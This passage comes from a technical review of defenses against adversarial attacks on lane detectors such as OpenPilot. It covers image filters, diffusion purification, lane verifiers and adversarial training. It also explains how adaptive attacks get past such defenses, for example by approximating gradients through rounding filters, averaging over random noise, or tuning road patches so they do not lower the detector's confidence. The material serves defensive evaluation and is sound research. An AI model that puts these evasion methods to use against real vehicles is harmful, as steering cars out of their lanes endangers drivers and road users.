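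Randomization did the same damage when the car ahead carried only random noise, which is hardly an attack. At 60 to 80 meters, the undefended network was off by 0.14 meters and the network defended by randomization was off by 24 meters. The researchers explain that a distant car covers few pixels, so random changes can erase the features the network needs. A lane line at that distance is even fewer pixels wide. They did not score lane lines, although the same network outputs them.

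### The test on dirty road patches

Sato and colleagues ran each transformation at several strengths, using the same video clips and success criteria as in their main tests.

| Transformation | Settings |
|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Quality 50, 40, 30, 20, 10 and 1 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 7 bits down to 2 |
| Gaussian noise | $\sigma$ from 0.001 to 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 0.1 to 13 gray levels |
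| Median blurring | Windows of 5, 10, 15 and 20 pixels |
| Autoencoder | Four networks, which compress the image to different degrees |

Two of the autoencoders came from an earlier defense called MagNet, built for tiny images of digits and everyday objects. The group designed the other two, with stronger compression, for OpenPilot's larger input. It trained all four on comma2k19 driving images but left out the test scenarios, so none could memorize the test roads.

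The group plotted the attack success rate and the benign-case success rate for every setting. Each method lowered attack success at some setting, but benign success fell as well. Wherever benign success stayed at 100%, the attack succeeded in 99% to 100% of the 80 scenarios, so the defense stopped it at most once.

Sato and colleagues suggest that these methods fail because they target noise that people can't see, and the gray values above support this explanation.

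The group describes no new optimization for this experiment, so it most likely reused patches made for the undefended detector. If so, the drops in attack success at strong settings overstate the protection. This matters little at mild settings, where the patches still succeed in 99% of scenarios and a better attack could gain almost nothing.

Some of the drop in attack success may not reflect protection, because success is measured as deviation from a drive without the patch. If the filter is also on during that drive and has erased the lane lines, the car may go off course in the same way with and without the patch, and the attack would count as a failure.

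The 100% success rate without attacks comes from a small test with a loose definition of success. The left and right attacks on a clip share the same attack-free drive, so the 80 scenarios include only 40 different attack-free drives, less than seven minutes in total. If a filter made the car leave its lane in 7% of such ten-second clips, there would still be about a one-in-20 chance of seeing no failure in 40. A car that wandered 70 centimeters on a highway would also count as a success. The mild settings may therefore worsen normal driving in ways this test could not detect, and they gave almost no protection against the attacks.

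### Filtering out false lines

*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* tested four of the five methods, all except the autoencoder, against stripes of sunlight that imitate lane lines. It applied each method to the frames in which the stripes had misled CLRerNet, HybridNets or TwinLiteNet, and checked whether the false line disappeared.

JPEG compression removed the most false lines. At quality 1, it removed 39% to 45% of them, depending on the detector, but at quality 30 or above it typically removed less than 25%. Rounding pixel values to 4 or 5 bits removed 10% to 12% for two of the detectors and up to 18% for CLRerNet. Gaussian noise and median blurring removed almost none at any setting.

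A general-purpose image filter can hardly erase the stripes and keep real lane lines, because the stripes are about as wide as real lines and just as distinct from their surroundings. The study didn't measure the filters' effect on real lines, but the researchers expect compression at quality 1 to harm normal lane keeping.

The selection of frames also makes the filters look more effective than they are. The score counts only frames where the stripes had already succeeded, so a filter can only help or do nothing. If it created a false line in a frame where the stripes had failed, the score would not include it. Some successes are also borderline, and almost any change to the image would reverse them.

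A defense that works on 45% of frames may still not keep a car in its lane. Suppose the correct frames are evenly mixed with the misread ones, and the car steers back at its maximum rate in each correct frame. The steering angle then builds up at 55% − 45% = 10% of the maximum rate. Deviation grows with the cube of time, so the car takes $\sqrt[3]{10} \approx 2.2$ times as long to reach the limit. At 65 mph, that is about 1.7 seconds instead of 0.8, still well within the 2.5 seconds allowed for a driver to react. This is a rough estimate, and a real controller would respond less evenly, but it shows how much a per-frame score can overstate protection.

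Tracking the lines over several frames with a Kalman filter worked better than altering the image. The filter predicts where each line should be next and gives less weight to detections that don't fit. This prevented the detector's false line from being accepted in 58.5% to 68% of cases. A false line that appears suddenly is easy to detect this way. A DRP patch bends the existing lane instead, and nobody seems to have tested whether tracking would detect that.

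### Gaussian noise in the Graz study

*Securing the Lane* (2025), from Graz University of Technology, reports a much better result for noise. It tested defenses against patch attacks on RESA, SCNN, ResNet-50 and ERFNet in the MetaDrive simulator. According to its abstract, Gaussian noise and adversarial training each significantly reduced attack success without compromising accuracy, while Gaussian blur "falls short of expectations". The abstract gives no success rates or noise levels.

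The blur result agrees with the results of the other two studies. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of nearby pixels, so it smears edges that a median filter would keep. Neither filter removes a large pattern without also damaging thin lines.

The noise result seems to contradict them, but the experiments have little in common:

| | DRP defense test | Shadow study | Graz study |
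|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | OpenPilot, 2019 | CLRerNet, HybridNets, TwinLiteNet | RESA, SCNN, ResNet-50, ERFNet |
| Attack | Gray stains, optimized over a drive | Stripes of sunlight | Optimized patch |
| Images | Recorded roads | Road images with stripes | MetaDrive simulator |
| Benign measure | Car stays in its lane | None | Accuracy |
| Effect of noise | None without harm to driving | Almost none | Significantly fewer successful attacks |

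The patch is the most likely reason for the difference. The 2024 study from Graz by Blazevic and colleagues used the same four detectors and the same simulator, so it is a reasonable guide to the later study's setup. The researchers adapted a method for fooling object detectors to make the network output a chosen false lane. They optimized each patch for a single camera frame and did not restrict it to gray stains, so it can depend on exact pixel values in one view. Against ERFNet, the car's movement alone made most attacks fail, and a little noise could plausibly break such fragile patches too. A DRP patch should be harder to break because it is optimized over a whole approach.

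The success criterion may also affect the results. The 2024 rule also counts an attack as successful if the car loses the lane lines and stops. If the 2025 study kept this rule, noise could lower the attack success rate by bringing lines back above the detection threshold. That would be useful, but it is different from stopping a patch that steers the car.

It is also unclear whether the 2025 study used noise as an input transformation. Blazevic and colleagues ended their 2024 paper by proposing Gaussian data augmentation, which adds noise to the training images. A network trained this way learns to find lanes despite noise, so its accuracy could well hold up. Sato and colleagues added noise to the input of a network that had not been trained on it. If the 2025 study followed the earlier proposal, its result and Sato's concern different defenses and don't conflict.

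Researchers could make a simple, direct comparison by training the same detector with and without noise and driving each version over both a single-frame patch and a DRP patch at the same $\sigma$. Until they do, the Graz finding is a reason to test noise further on lane detectors, but only weak evidence about how well noise defends against the DRP attack.

### Rebuilding the image with a diffusion model

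A diffusion model generates images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. It can also clean up an existing image. The best-known method, DiffPure, adds a limited amount of noise to the image $x$ and then lets the model remove it:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 toward 0 as the share of noise grows. In this method, called purification, the model should rebuild the scene without the attack because it was trained on real photographs.

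The amount of noise is hard to choose for road images. With pixel values scaled from −1 to 1 and $\bar\alpha_t = 0.9$, the noise has a standard deviation of about 40 gray levels. That hides a perturbation of two levels, but a stain with a contrast of 50 levels keeps 47 of them across hundreds of pixels, and the model is unlikely to remove it because it looks like ordinary dirt. More noise would hide the stain, but it would hide the distant lane lines first. The model would then have to fill in the missing lines, and plausible lines in the wrong place could steer the car as badly as a patch.

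Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to lane detection in *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*. They attacked the map-building network MapTR in three ways: with faint noise, a roadside patch, and realistic scene changes such as shadows and wet asphalt. The table shows how many road boundaries MapTR detected per scene. Without an attack, it detected 8.14.

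| Attack | No defense | JPEG, quality 75 | Median, 3-pixel window | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise | 2.28 | 5.45 | 7.01 | 6.99 |
| Roadside patch | 6.58 | 7.61 | 7.93 | 7.89 |
| Realistic changes | 3.44 | 4.35 | 5.12 | 4.97 |

DiffPure restored about 80% of the detections lost to faint noise but only 33% of those lost to realistic changes. A simple median filter did slightly better in every row, so DiffPure had no advantage here even though it needs much more computation.

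The defenses worked better against attacks that looked less natural. Two AI models judged at most 9% of the images with the colorful roadside patch to be realistic, compared with 28% to 52% of those with noise and 80% to 84% of those with realistic changes. The median filter restored 87% of the detections lost to the patch, 81% of those lost to noise and 36% of those lost to realistic changes. A DRP patch consists of gray stains that most drivers in the survey did not find alarming, so it is probably closer to the realistic changes than to the roadside patch.

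In a second experiment, the attack made MapTR detect boundaries that did not exist. Only the realistic changes had this effect, adding 1.88 detections per scene. DiffPure removed 78% of these extra detections, the median filter 32% and JPEG compression 7%. However, a purifier that erased boundaries indiscriminately would also remove many false ones. The published counts don't include clean images after purification, which would show whether this happened. The counts also don't show whether the restored boundaries were in the right places.

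Chen, Wang and colleagues tested a purifier, DiffPIR, which reduced the average distance error within 20 meters under the strongest attack from 34.5 to 5.0 meters, about as well as randomization. They also ran it on images with only random noise on the car ahead, which approximates its effect on clean images. DiffPIR did much less damage at long range than randomization, but it still increased the error at 60 to 80 meters from 0.14 to 5.3 meters.

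DiffPIR was also far too slow, taking one to two seconds per image, while OpenPilot processes a new frame every 50 milliseconds. At 65 mph, the car would travel 29 to 58 meters before the first cleaned image was ready, which could be the entire length of a road patch. The simpler filters took about 20 milliseconds, which fits between two frames but uses 40% of the available time.

Running a filter only when something seems wrong would limit both the delay and the harm to ordinary driving. *Lost in Fog* (2026) argues for this approach after testing six off-the-shelf preprocessing methods on a driving model that also processes language. None significantly improved the planned path under noise, darkness or fog. The best average gain was 0.7 meters, on errors of 21 to 24 meters. The paper warns that applying a defense to every image can increase overall risk, because mild disturbances are much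 more common than severe ones.

To counter a road patch, the car would need a signal to switch the filter on in time. One candidate is the early drop in OpenPilot's confidence that Liang, Jiao and colleagues observed, but it would help only if the filter works.

Purifiers designed for patches may do better. *DisPatch* (2025) uses diffusion models to neutralize patches aimed at object detectors. No published study appears to have tested *DisPatch*, or any other diffusion-based purification, on a lane detector facing a road patch. A first test would not need a fast purifier, since a simulated drive on recorded video can pause while each frame is cleaned. The 40 comma2k19 clips would be enough for a first test, as long as the researchers also simulate the drives without a patch and report how far the car strays from the lane center.

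## Attacks optimized again with the defense in place

The uncertainty-based defense by Jiao and colleagues cut OpenPilot's deviation by 55% to 91%, which looks far better than anything the input transformations achieved. But they report no adaptive attack on it, and security researchers have learned to distrust any defense that hasn't been tested against a good one.

### What makes an attack adaptive

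*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) set out the standard for adaptive attacks, which are designed after the defender has fixed every detail of the defense. The attacker uses knowledge of the defense and is limited only by the threat model, which lists what attackers may know and change. For a DRP patch, the threat model would restrict changes to gray stains, cap the share of pixels that may change and require the lane lines to stay intact.

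Let $\Delta$ be the set of patches that respect these limits, and $D(h, \delta)$ the deviation that patch $\delta$ causes in a car steering by detector $h$. An old patch $\delta_{\text{old}}$ comes from optimizing against the undefended detector $f$. With the defense $g$ in place, it still belongs to $\Delta$, so

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} D(f \circ g,\, \delta) \;\ge\; D(f \circ g,\, \delta_{\text{old}})$$

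Here $f \circ g$ is the defended detector. Safety depends on the left side, but a test with the old patch measures the right side. Such a test therefore gives only a lower bound on the harm an attacker can do, and the true figure may be much higher.

A stronger attack isn't necessarily adaptive. *IAP* (2025) describes nearly invisible patches optimized against undefended image classifiers. They succeeded in 100% of cases against SAC, a defense that finds and removes patches, compared with 11.6% for the best rival attack. A transferred attack, made for a different model, isn't adaptive either, although it can expose weaknesses that a direct attack misses. Reusing an attack that broke an earlier defense is a subtler mistake, because the attack may not suit the new one. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that this mistake is common.

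### Could a real attacker do it?

The case for adaptive testing is that attackers can study a defense once it is on the road and then optimize a new patch against it. If they can do both, an old patch's failure doesn't show that the car is safe.

The first premise clearly holds for OpenPilot, whose code is public. For other cars, Jiao and colleagues assume that an attacker can obtain the same model and reverse engineer it, which takes skill and money. Jing and colleagues partly did this with a Tesla. Sato and colleagues knew of no other production lane-centering system with open code, so they could not test whether their patches would transfer to one.

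Secrecy makes attacks harder, but a leak could end that protection. Athalye and colleagues accept that a defender may keep some things secret, such as the network's weights, but they argue that any credible threat model should assume the attacker knows the architecture and training method and can query the system. Queries are enough for a black-box attack. In Sato and Chen's 2021 tests, black-box attacks succeeded less often than white-box ones but still worked against every detector. A carmaker that relies on secrecy should at least test a black-box attack on the defended system.

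The other common reply is that physical road patches are hard to make. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, argue that attacks usually weaken in the physical world, so digital tests are harder on a defense. But a re-optimized patch costs no more to print and lay than the old one. Re-optimizing mostly takes extra computing time, which Athalye and colleagues refuse to count as robustness. Some attacks need no printing. The sunlight stripes in *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* come from shaped objects on private property, so the attacker never alters the road.

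Physical limits could still help a defense in a way that digital studies miss. For example, a stain must be large to survive heavy blurring, and there may be few large stains that drivers would ignore. Testing this requires an adaptive attack under the same physical limits as the original attack.

Old patches are still useful for a quick first test, because a defense that fails against them needs no further testing. The adaptive standard doesn't apply to ordinary shadows and tire marks, which don't change in response to a defense.

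### Why blocked and random gradients rarely stop an attack

Many defenses contain steps that block gradients. JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction, for example, both round numbers. A slightly brighter pixel usually rounds to the same value, so the gradient is zero and the optimizer has no direction to follow. Athalye and colleagues call this an obfuscated gradient. The defense looks robust because the optimizer fails to find an effective patch, even though one may exist.

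Their remedy is to run the real defense when computing the detector's output, but to replace it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Most input transformations change the image only a little, so that $g(x) \approx x$, and the attacker can simply pretend that the transformation does nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

With 3-bit rounding, for example, a pixel value of 110 becomes 109, and raising it to 115 changes nothing. The network's gradient at 109 may still indicate that a brighter pixel would bend the predicted lane. If the optimizer keeps raising the pixel, it eventually passes 127.5 and the rounded value jumps to 146. The approximation therefore gives the right direction, even though almost every step leaves the rounded value unchanged. The attack needs more steps than usual, and it has to keep the real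 defense in the forward calculation. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation there too, their attacks became far weaker or failed completely.

Random defenses cause a different problem. If the system adds fresh noise to every image, a gradient computed for one noise pattern may be useless for the next. The attacker can average over $k$ random draws $t_1, \dots, t_k$:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

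Averaging over $k$ random draws shrinks the random error by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$, so ten draws leave about a third of it. Ten were enough for Athalye and colleagues to break a defense that randomly switched off parts of the network. They also broke a defense that randomly resized and padded the image. Its designers had dismissed an attack over so many random choices as computationally impossible. The classifier kept 32.8% accuracy under the designers' own strongest attack, but averaging reduced that to zero.

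Noise may hinder a DRP-style attack even less, since its objective already sums the patch's effect over many frames. If the defense draws new noise for each frame, a single pass through the clip averages over those draws.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a 2018 machine learning conference, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. One of the six was *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, which had tested JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction on image classifiers. Its best transformations had kept accuracy above 60%, but the new attack reduced accuracy to zero. The attack made faint changes to the whole image, so the result doesn't predict a success rate for road patches, but the same techniques work on any image filter in front of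 a lane detector. The other two defenses used adversarial training, and their reported robustness held up.

An attack may be failing for the wrong reason if, for instance, a black-box attack beats a white-box one or a larger allowed change doesn't raise the success rate. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that the absence of such symptoms proves little, and they are particularly concerned with defenses that inject noise. The symptoms are still worth checking for in lane detectors, because a similar sign appeared when lines made for LaneATT misled PolyLaneNet more often than lines made for PolyLaneNet did.

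### Weak adaptive tests

By 2020, nearly all new defenses came with an adaptive test. Tramèr and colleagues used existing techniques to break thirteen defenses from leading conferences, although almost all had been tested this way. The original tests had often been too complicated or had optimized a quantity that didn't match the criterion for a successful attack. Tramèr and colleagues recommend attacking the whole defense at once where possible and adding complexity only when a simple attack fails. They found no recipe that works for all defenses, so adaptive attacks have to be tailored to each one.

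The choice of objective matters when attacking lane detectors. Sato and Chen optimized the expected road center, but an attack on a segmentation model can score well on this objective merely by erasing lane lines. The search may then stall at a high score while the car still drives straight, which could be mistaken for robustness when the detector has a defense.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defenses and found that adaptive attacks substantially bypass many of them. SAC was easy to bypass. PAD, which uses a large segmentation model to find patches, held up well. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of optimizing through such a complex model. That explanation is a reason to be wary of relying on PAD, because difficult gradients also made the 2018 defenses look stronger than they were. PAD also takes about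 30 seconds per image, which makes it slow to attack thoroughly and too slow for steering a car.

Zheng and colleagues give a more reassuring explanation for another defense, Jedi, which looks for areas with unusually dense, irregular detail. An attacker can avoid such detail, but they say the patch then works less well. If so, Jedi limits which patches can succeed, whatever optimizer the attacker uses. It might do little against DRP patches, though, because they already have to look like ordinary dirt.

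Zhang, Chang and colleagues show how much results can depend on the choice of adaptive attack. Their defense for person detectors blurs regions with unusually strong contrasts. They tested it against three attacks. The first followed the gradient through the whole system, the second also penalized strong contrasts in the patch, and the third kept the patch's brightness within a range too narrow to trigger the blurring. The table gives the detector's average precision under each attack, where 100 is perfect.

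| Attack | Blurring alone | Blurring and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient through the whole system | 71.7 | 90.0 |
| Penalty on contrast | 71.9 | 88.0 |
| Narrow brightness range | 58.8 | 92.7 |

The narrow range was by far the strongest attack on blurring alone but the weakest on the combination. Testing with only one attack could have made one of the two versions look more robust than it was, so the researchers report the lowest score for each. The narrow range allowed changes of about 43 gray levels, more than twice the average change in even the brightest DRP patches, so a contrast filter of this kind might miss most stains even if they were not adapted to evade it.

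The study also found that putting a JPEG-based filter in front of an adversarially trained detector lowered its precision from 55.5 to 52.6 under an adaptive patch attack and from 96.0 to 89.9 on clean images.

Certified defenses prove that no patch within stated limits can succeed, which removes the need to search for a better attack within those limits. According to Zheng and colleagues, existing certified defenses need limits on the number and size of patches. These methods assume small, local patches, which are very different from a 36-meter patch that fills much of the lane.

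### A verifier for detected lane lines

One published lane defense did face adaptive attacks. Xu, Ju and Wagner (2021), in *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack*, leave the detector unchanged and check each line it returns:

1. Software fits a cubic curve to the detected line.
2. At each point of the curve, it cuts out a thin row of pixels at right angles to it.
3. It stacks the rows into a straightened picture of the line, 128 by 40 pixels, which removes the effects of perspective and curvature.
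4. A small network classifies the picture as a real or fake line.

The real lines used for training came from the labeled TuSimple images. The researchers made the fake lines by drawing curves that start on a real line and drift away from it farther ahead. They also used adversarial training on the verifier. The verifier adds about 3 milliseconds per image, so speed is not an obstacle to using it.

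Xu and colleagues tested it with LaneNet, a segmentation model. The bounded attack could change every pixel, but each by no more than 8/255 of the brightness range, or 8 gray levels. This corresponds to tampering with the camera feed and is very different from placing a patch on the road. The two patch attacks could change pixels without limit inside a square. One square had a fixed size in the image, and the other shrank with distance like a real object of about three by three feet on the road. The researchers ran all three attacks in non-adaptive and adaptive versions.

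| Attack | Fakes detected, non-adaptive | Fakes detected, adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, 8/255 | 96.1% | 90.2% |
| Patch, fixed size | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Patch, scaled with distance | 98.3% | 97.7% |

The verifier accepted about 95% of real lines or slightly more in these tests. A car has two lines to check 20 times a second, so if the errors were independent, the verifier would reject a real line about twice a second. Allowing only 1% false alarms would reduce this to once every 2.5 seconds, but then 50% of the adaptive bounded fakes and 7% to 10% of the patch fakes would get through.

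The adaptive attack was also weaker than it could have been. The straightening step blocks gradients, so Xu and colleagues worked in two stages. They first altered the image until LaneNet detected the chosen false line. They then altered the straightened picture until the verifier accepted it, and copied those pixels back into the image. The second stage ignored any damage it might do to the result of the first. Repeating the two stages up to four times reduced the share of undetected fakes from 9.8% to 4.4%, whereas a well-designed attack shouldn't get weaker with more repetitions. Xu and colleagues leave a differentiable attack on the whole system to future work. It looks feasible, because once the attacker has chosen a false line, straightening the image along it is ordinary resampling, which has gradients.

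The patch results have a more serious problem, because the researchers did not test the verifier on the lines LaneNet detected. The patches could not redraw a whole lane, and LaneNet's detections overlapped only slightly with the intended false line, so they straightened the image along the intended line for the check. The 98% detection rate mostly shows that the verifier can recognize a stretch of road without a lane line. It doesn't show whether the verifier would notice a real line that a patch has bent by half a meter.

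In OpenPilot, a verifier that rejects the false lane lines could leave the car following the path the network predicts directly, which DRP patches also bend and the verifier doesn't check. Xu and colleagues leave open what a car should do after an alarm.

### What an adequate lane test needs

In a convincing test of a lane defense, researchers would optimize the patch again for the defended system, measure deviation in a closed loop, and start the car from several positions, since a patch or a defense may work only from the view it was tuned for. They would also report benign driving at the same setting that stopped the attack, because using a strict threshold in one test and a lenient one in the other can make any defense look good.

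| Defense | Patch optimized against it | Several vehicle positions | Closed loop | Benign results, same setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five input transformations | None reported | 40 clips, no varied starts reported | Yes | Yes |
| Uncertainty-based planning | None reported | Three distances to the patch | Yes | Partly |
| Lane verifier | Yes, in two stages | Patch at varying distances | No | Yes |
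| Filters against sunlight stripes | None reported | Separate images | No | No |

No published lane defense appears to meet all four. The gap matters most for the uncertainty-based defense, because it has good results and an obvious weak point. A patch that bent the path while keeping OpenPilot's confidence high would never trigger the defense. Every effective patch in the published tests lowered confidence, but none of the attackers was trying to avoid that, so the existing data don't show whether such a patch exists.

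Testing an attack optimized against the defense would take only the existing video clips and a small change to the DRP objective to penalize lowering confidence. If the attack failed, the researchers could allow longer or brighter patches, which should raise its success rate. If the rate didn't rise, the problem would probably be the optimizer.

Evaluators should also count results scenario by scenario, as Athalye and colleagues suggest. If the old patches succeed in 30 of 80 scenarios and the new ones in 40 others, the better attack alone has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can choose the patch for each road succeeds in 70 scenarios, or 88%.

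Testing a defense with attacks optimized against it is practical. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* reports two adaptive attacks on its defense, as well as closed-loop driving in simulation and the physical world. However, that defense protects a car's estimate of its position, not the lane detector itself.

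## Adversarial training of lane detectors

Adversarial training withstood the attacks that Athalye and colleagues used to break other defenses in 2018. It changes the detector's weights, so the finished network has no separate filter for an attacker to bypass and runs as fast as before. However, training takes longer, and the detector may perform worse on ordinary roads.

### Training against the worst allowed change

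Ordinary training minimizes the average error on the images as they are. Adversarial training minimizes the error that remains after an attacker has made the most harmful change available. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, give the standard objective, which for a lane detector reads

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(I,\,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(I+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

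As before, $f_\theta$ is the detector with weights $\theta$, $I$ is the image, $y$ is the true lane positions and $\mathcal{L}$ is the error. The change $\delta$ has one value for each color channel of each pixel, and $\Delta$ is the set of changes the attacker may make.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite its name, climbs toward a higher error in small steps:

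$$\delta_{k+1} = \Pi_\Delta\Big[\delta_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_\delta\, \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(I+\delta_k),\, y)\big)\Big]$$

Here $k$ counts the steps and $\alpha$ is the step size. The gradient $\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L}$ shows how the error responds to each pixel, and $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only its sign. The projection $\Pi_\Delta$ moves the result back to the nearest allowed change. Suppose pixels may change by at most 8 gray levels and $\alpha$ is 2. If brightening a pixel raises the error, the pixel gains 2 levels per step, reaches the limit after four steps and stays there unless the gradient's sign flips.

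One training step then works as follows:

1. Take a batch of road images and start with a random allowed change to each.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD for $K$ steps.
3. Run the detector on the altered images and adjust the weights to reduce the error, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\, \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(I+\delta_K),\, y)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

Adversarial training computes new perturbations for each batch of images, using the network's updated weights. If it reused a fixed set of attacked images, the network could learn to handle those images and still fail on new ones.

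Each PGD step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, and the weight update requires one more of each. Training a detector with ten attack steps therefore takes about 11 times as long as standard training.

### Small changes everywhere or large changes on the road

The choice of $\Delta$ determines which changes the network learns to resist. Whole-image training lets every pixel change, but only by a small amount $\varepsilon$, often 8 gray levels. Patch training allows large changes inside the patch and none outside it. Whole-image training therefore excludes a stain that brightens the asphalt by 50 levels, and patch training excludes a faint pattern in the sky. PGD only generates changes within $\Delta$, so the network is not trained directly on the excluded ones.

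Protection from whole-image training can fail to carry over to patches, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that after such training, changing every pixel by 8 levels moves a detected line by at most 10 pixels. If half of that sensitivity lies in the area a patch covers, and the line moves in proportion to the change, a patch that changes pixels by 40 levels could move it by $10 \times 0.5 \times 40/8 = 25$ pixels. Much of a lane detector's sensitivity is probably on the road surface, because the lines are there.

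Wu and colleagues measured this gap in image classifiers. A 20-step attack that changed each pixel by up to 8 gray levels reduced an ordinary face recognition network to 0% accuracy, while a network with whole-image training kept 74%. The researchers then allowed large changes, but only within a pair of eyeglass frames covering 6.5% of the pixels. Strong versions of this attack reduced even the most robust network with whole-image training to below 40% accuracy. That network also recognized fewer than 70% of unaltered faces, compared with 98.9% for the ordinary network.

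On 40 images of stop signs with optimized stickers, the best network trained against whole-image perturbations classified fewer than 50% correctly. Wu and colleagues trained another network against patches. For each training image, they searched for the most harmful position of a small rectangle and then optimized its contents with PGD. This network classified over 90% of the signs correctly even though the stickers had a different shape from the training rectangles, so the training patch doesn't have to match the attacker's exactly.

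The mismatch may be smaller for the DRP attack, whose patches change pixels much less on average than the eyeglass frames did. Whole-image training might therefore give some protection against the faintest patches, but there seems to be no published test of this.

Patches and whole-image changes also cause different errors. When testing their lane verifier, Xu and colleagues found that faint changes to every pixel could rearrange all the detected lines, while a patch moved lines only nearby. Whole-image training therefore partly targets errors that a small patch cannot cause. This difference should matter less for the DRP attack because its 36-meter road patch fills much of the lane.

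### Patches that work in many images

A road patch has to work in every frame as the car approaches, which makes it expensive to simulate during training. Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, studied the extreme case, a universal patch, which is a single pattern that fools a network in almost any image. Their objective moves the maximum outside the average:

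$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\xi \in \mathcal{S}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(I,\,y),\,r}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(F(I,\xi,r)),\, y\big)$$

Here $\xi$ is the patch, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed patches, and $F$ pastes the patch into the image at a random position $r$. The attacker must now choose one patch for all images. Finding a good patch takes many images and steps, and the next weight update makes that patch outdated.

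Metzen and colleagues avoid starting over by keeping a store of patches and improving them throughout training. For each image, their program picks a stored patch $\Xi$, improves it with $K$ attack steps to $\xi_K$, trains the network on the result, and moves the stored patch part of the way toward the improved one:

$$\Xi \leftarrow (1-\sigma)\,\Xi + \sigma\,\xi_K$$

The image classification experiments used $K = 5$ and $\sigma = 0.25$. Since one weight update changes the network only slightly, a stored patch remains a good starting point. Storing 1,000 patches, each aimed at a particular wrong answer, keeps the network from adapting to just one pattern.

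The table shows results for a classifier that sorts small photographs into 200 categories, with a patch covering 14% of the image. The last column gives accuracy under the strongest of four kinds of attack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55% | 2% |
| A new patch for every image | 57% | 6% |
| One stored patch | 49% | 9% |
| 1,000 stored patches | 59% | 53% |

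Training on a new patch for every image barely helped, because five steps from a random start produce only weak patches. The network trained with one stored patch looked fairly robust at first, with 41% accuracy against attacks that started from random pixels, but its accuracy fell to 9% against attacks that started from pieces of real photographs. The 53% is more credible because Metzen and colleagues optimized new patches against every trained network, using 2,500 steps and many step sizes.

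In the same study, a patch covering 0.45% of the image lowered an ordinary traffic-light detector's average precision from 0.41 to 0.09. The best adversarially trained version scored 0.38 under attack and still scored 0.41 on clean images, although its clean recall fell slightly, from 0.47 to 0.45.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes the extra computation for this method as minimal. It is minimal compared with other adversarial training, which took only about an hour less on the photographs. But this method took two days, more than four times as long as ordinary training, which took about 11 hours on the same processor.

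A DRP patch has to work throughout one approach on one road, so it is more general than a patch made for a single image but less general than a universal patch. At 20 frames per second, a one-second approach has 20 frames, so ten attack steps take 200 forward and backward passes for one patch. If all 20 frames have marked lane lines, the detector can train on all of them, but each training image still takes about 11 times the usual computation. TuSimple marks only the last frame of each clip, so training on it would take about 201 passes for one usable image. Running the original detector on the clean frames would reduce this by providing labels for the unmarked ones, because the patch doesn't move the real lines.

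Ten steps are probably far too few, though. Blazevic and colleagues used 250 to 500 rounds for patches that had to work in only one frame. Simulating the drive adds further delay, because the software can't render a frame until it has computed how the previous ones turned the car. Storing one patch per road, and improving it each time training returns to that road, could help here too.

Training against universal patches alone could leave a detector vulnerable to patches tailored to one road. In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) trained a classifier on patches optimized for individual images. Its error rate was then about 9% under universal patches, hardly more than on clean images, but 45% under patches tailored to each image.

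### What changes for a lane detector

Many lane detection errors don't affect steering, whereas a classifier's only possible error is choosing the wrong category. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the average error over all pixels, the easiest way for PGD to increase it may be to erase the far line of the neighboring lane. The network would then be trained to keep that line, but not to resist attacks that bend the predicted path. Wu and colleagues recommend training against any error, so that the defender doesn't have to guess the attacker's goal. For lane centering the goal is clear, and the attack in step 2 could optimize it directly, for example by bending the predicted path as the DRP attack does, to the left half of the time and to the right otherwise. Step 3 would keep the usual error over line positions.

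Perspective also complicates training, because a patch's size and shape in the image change with distance. With the 1,000-pixel camera from the earlier examples, a stain one meter square is 100 pixels wide and 11 pixels tall at a distance of 10 meters, but 25 pixels wide and less than one pixel tall at 40 meters. Training on patches at one fixed place in the image would prepare the detector for only one of these views. Rao and colleagues trained a network on German traffic signs with patches in a fixed position. Its error rate was 3% when the attacker used that position and 86% when the attacker could choose random positions.

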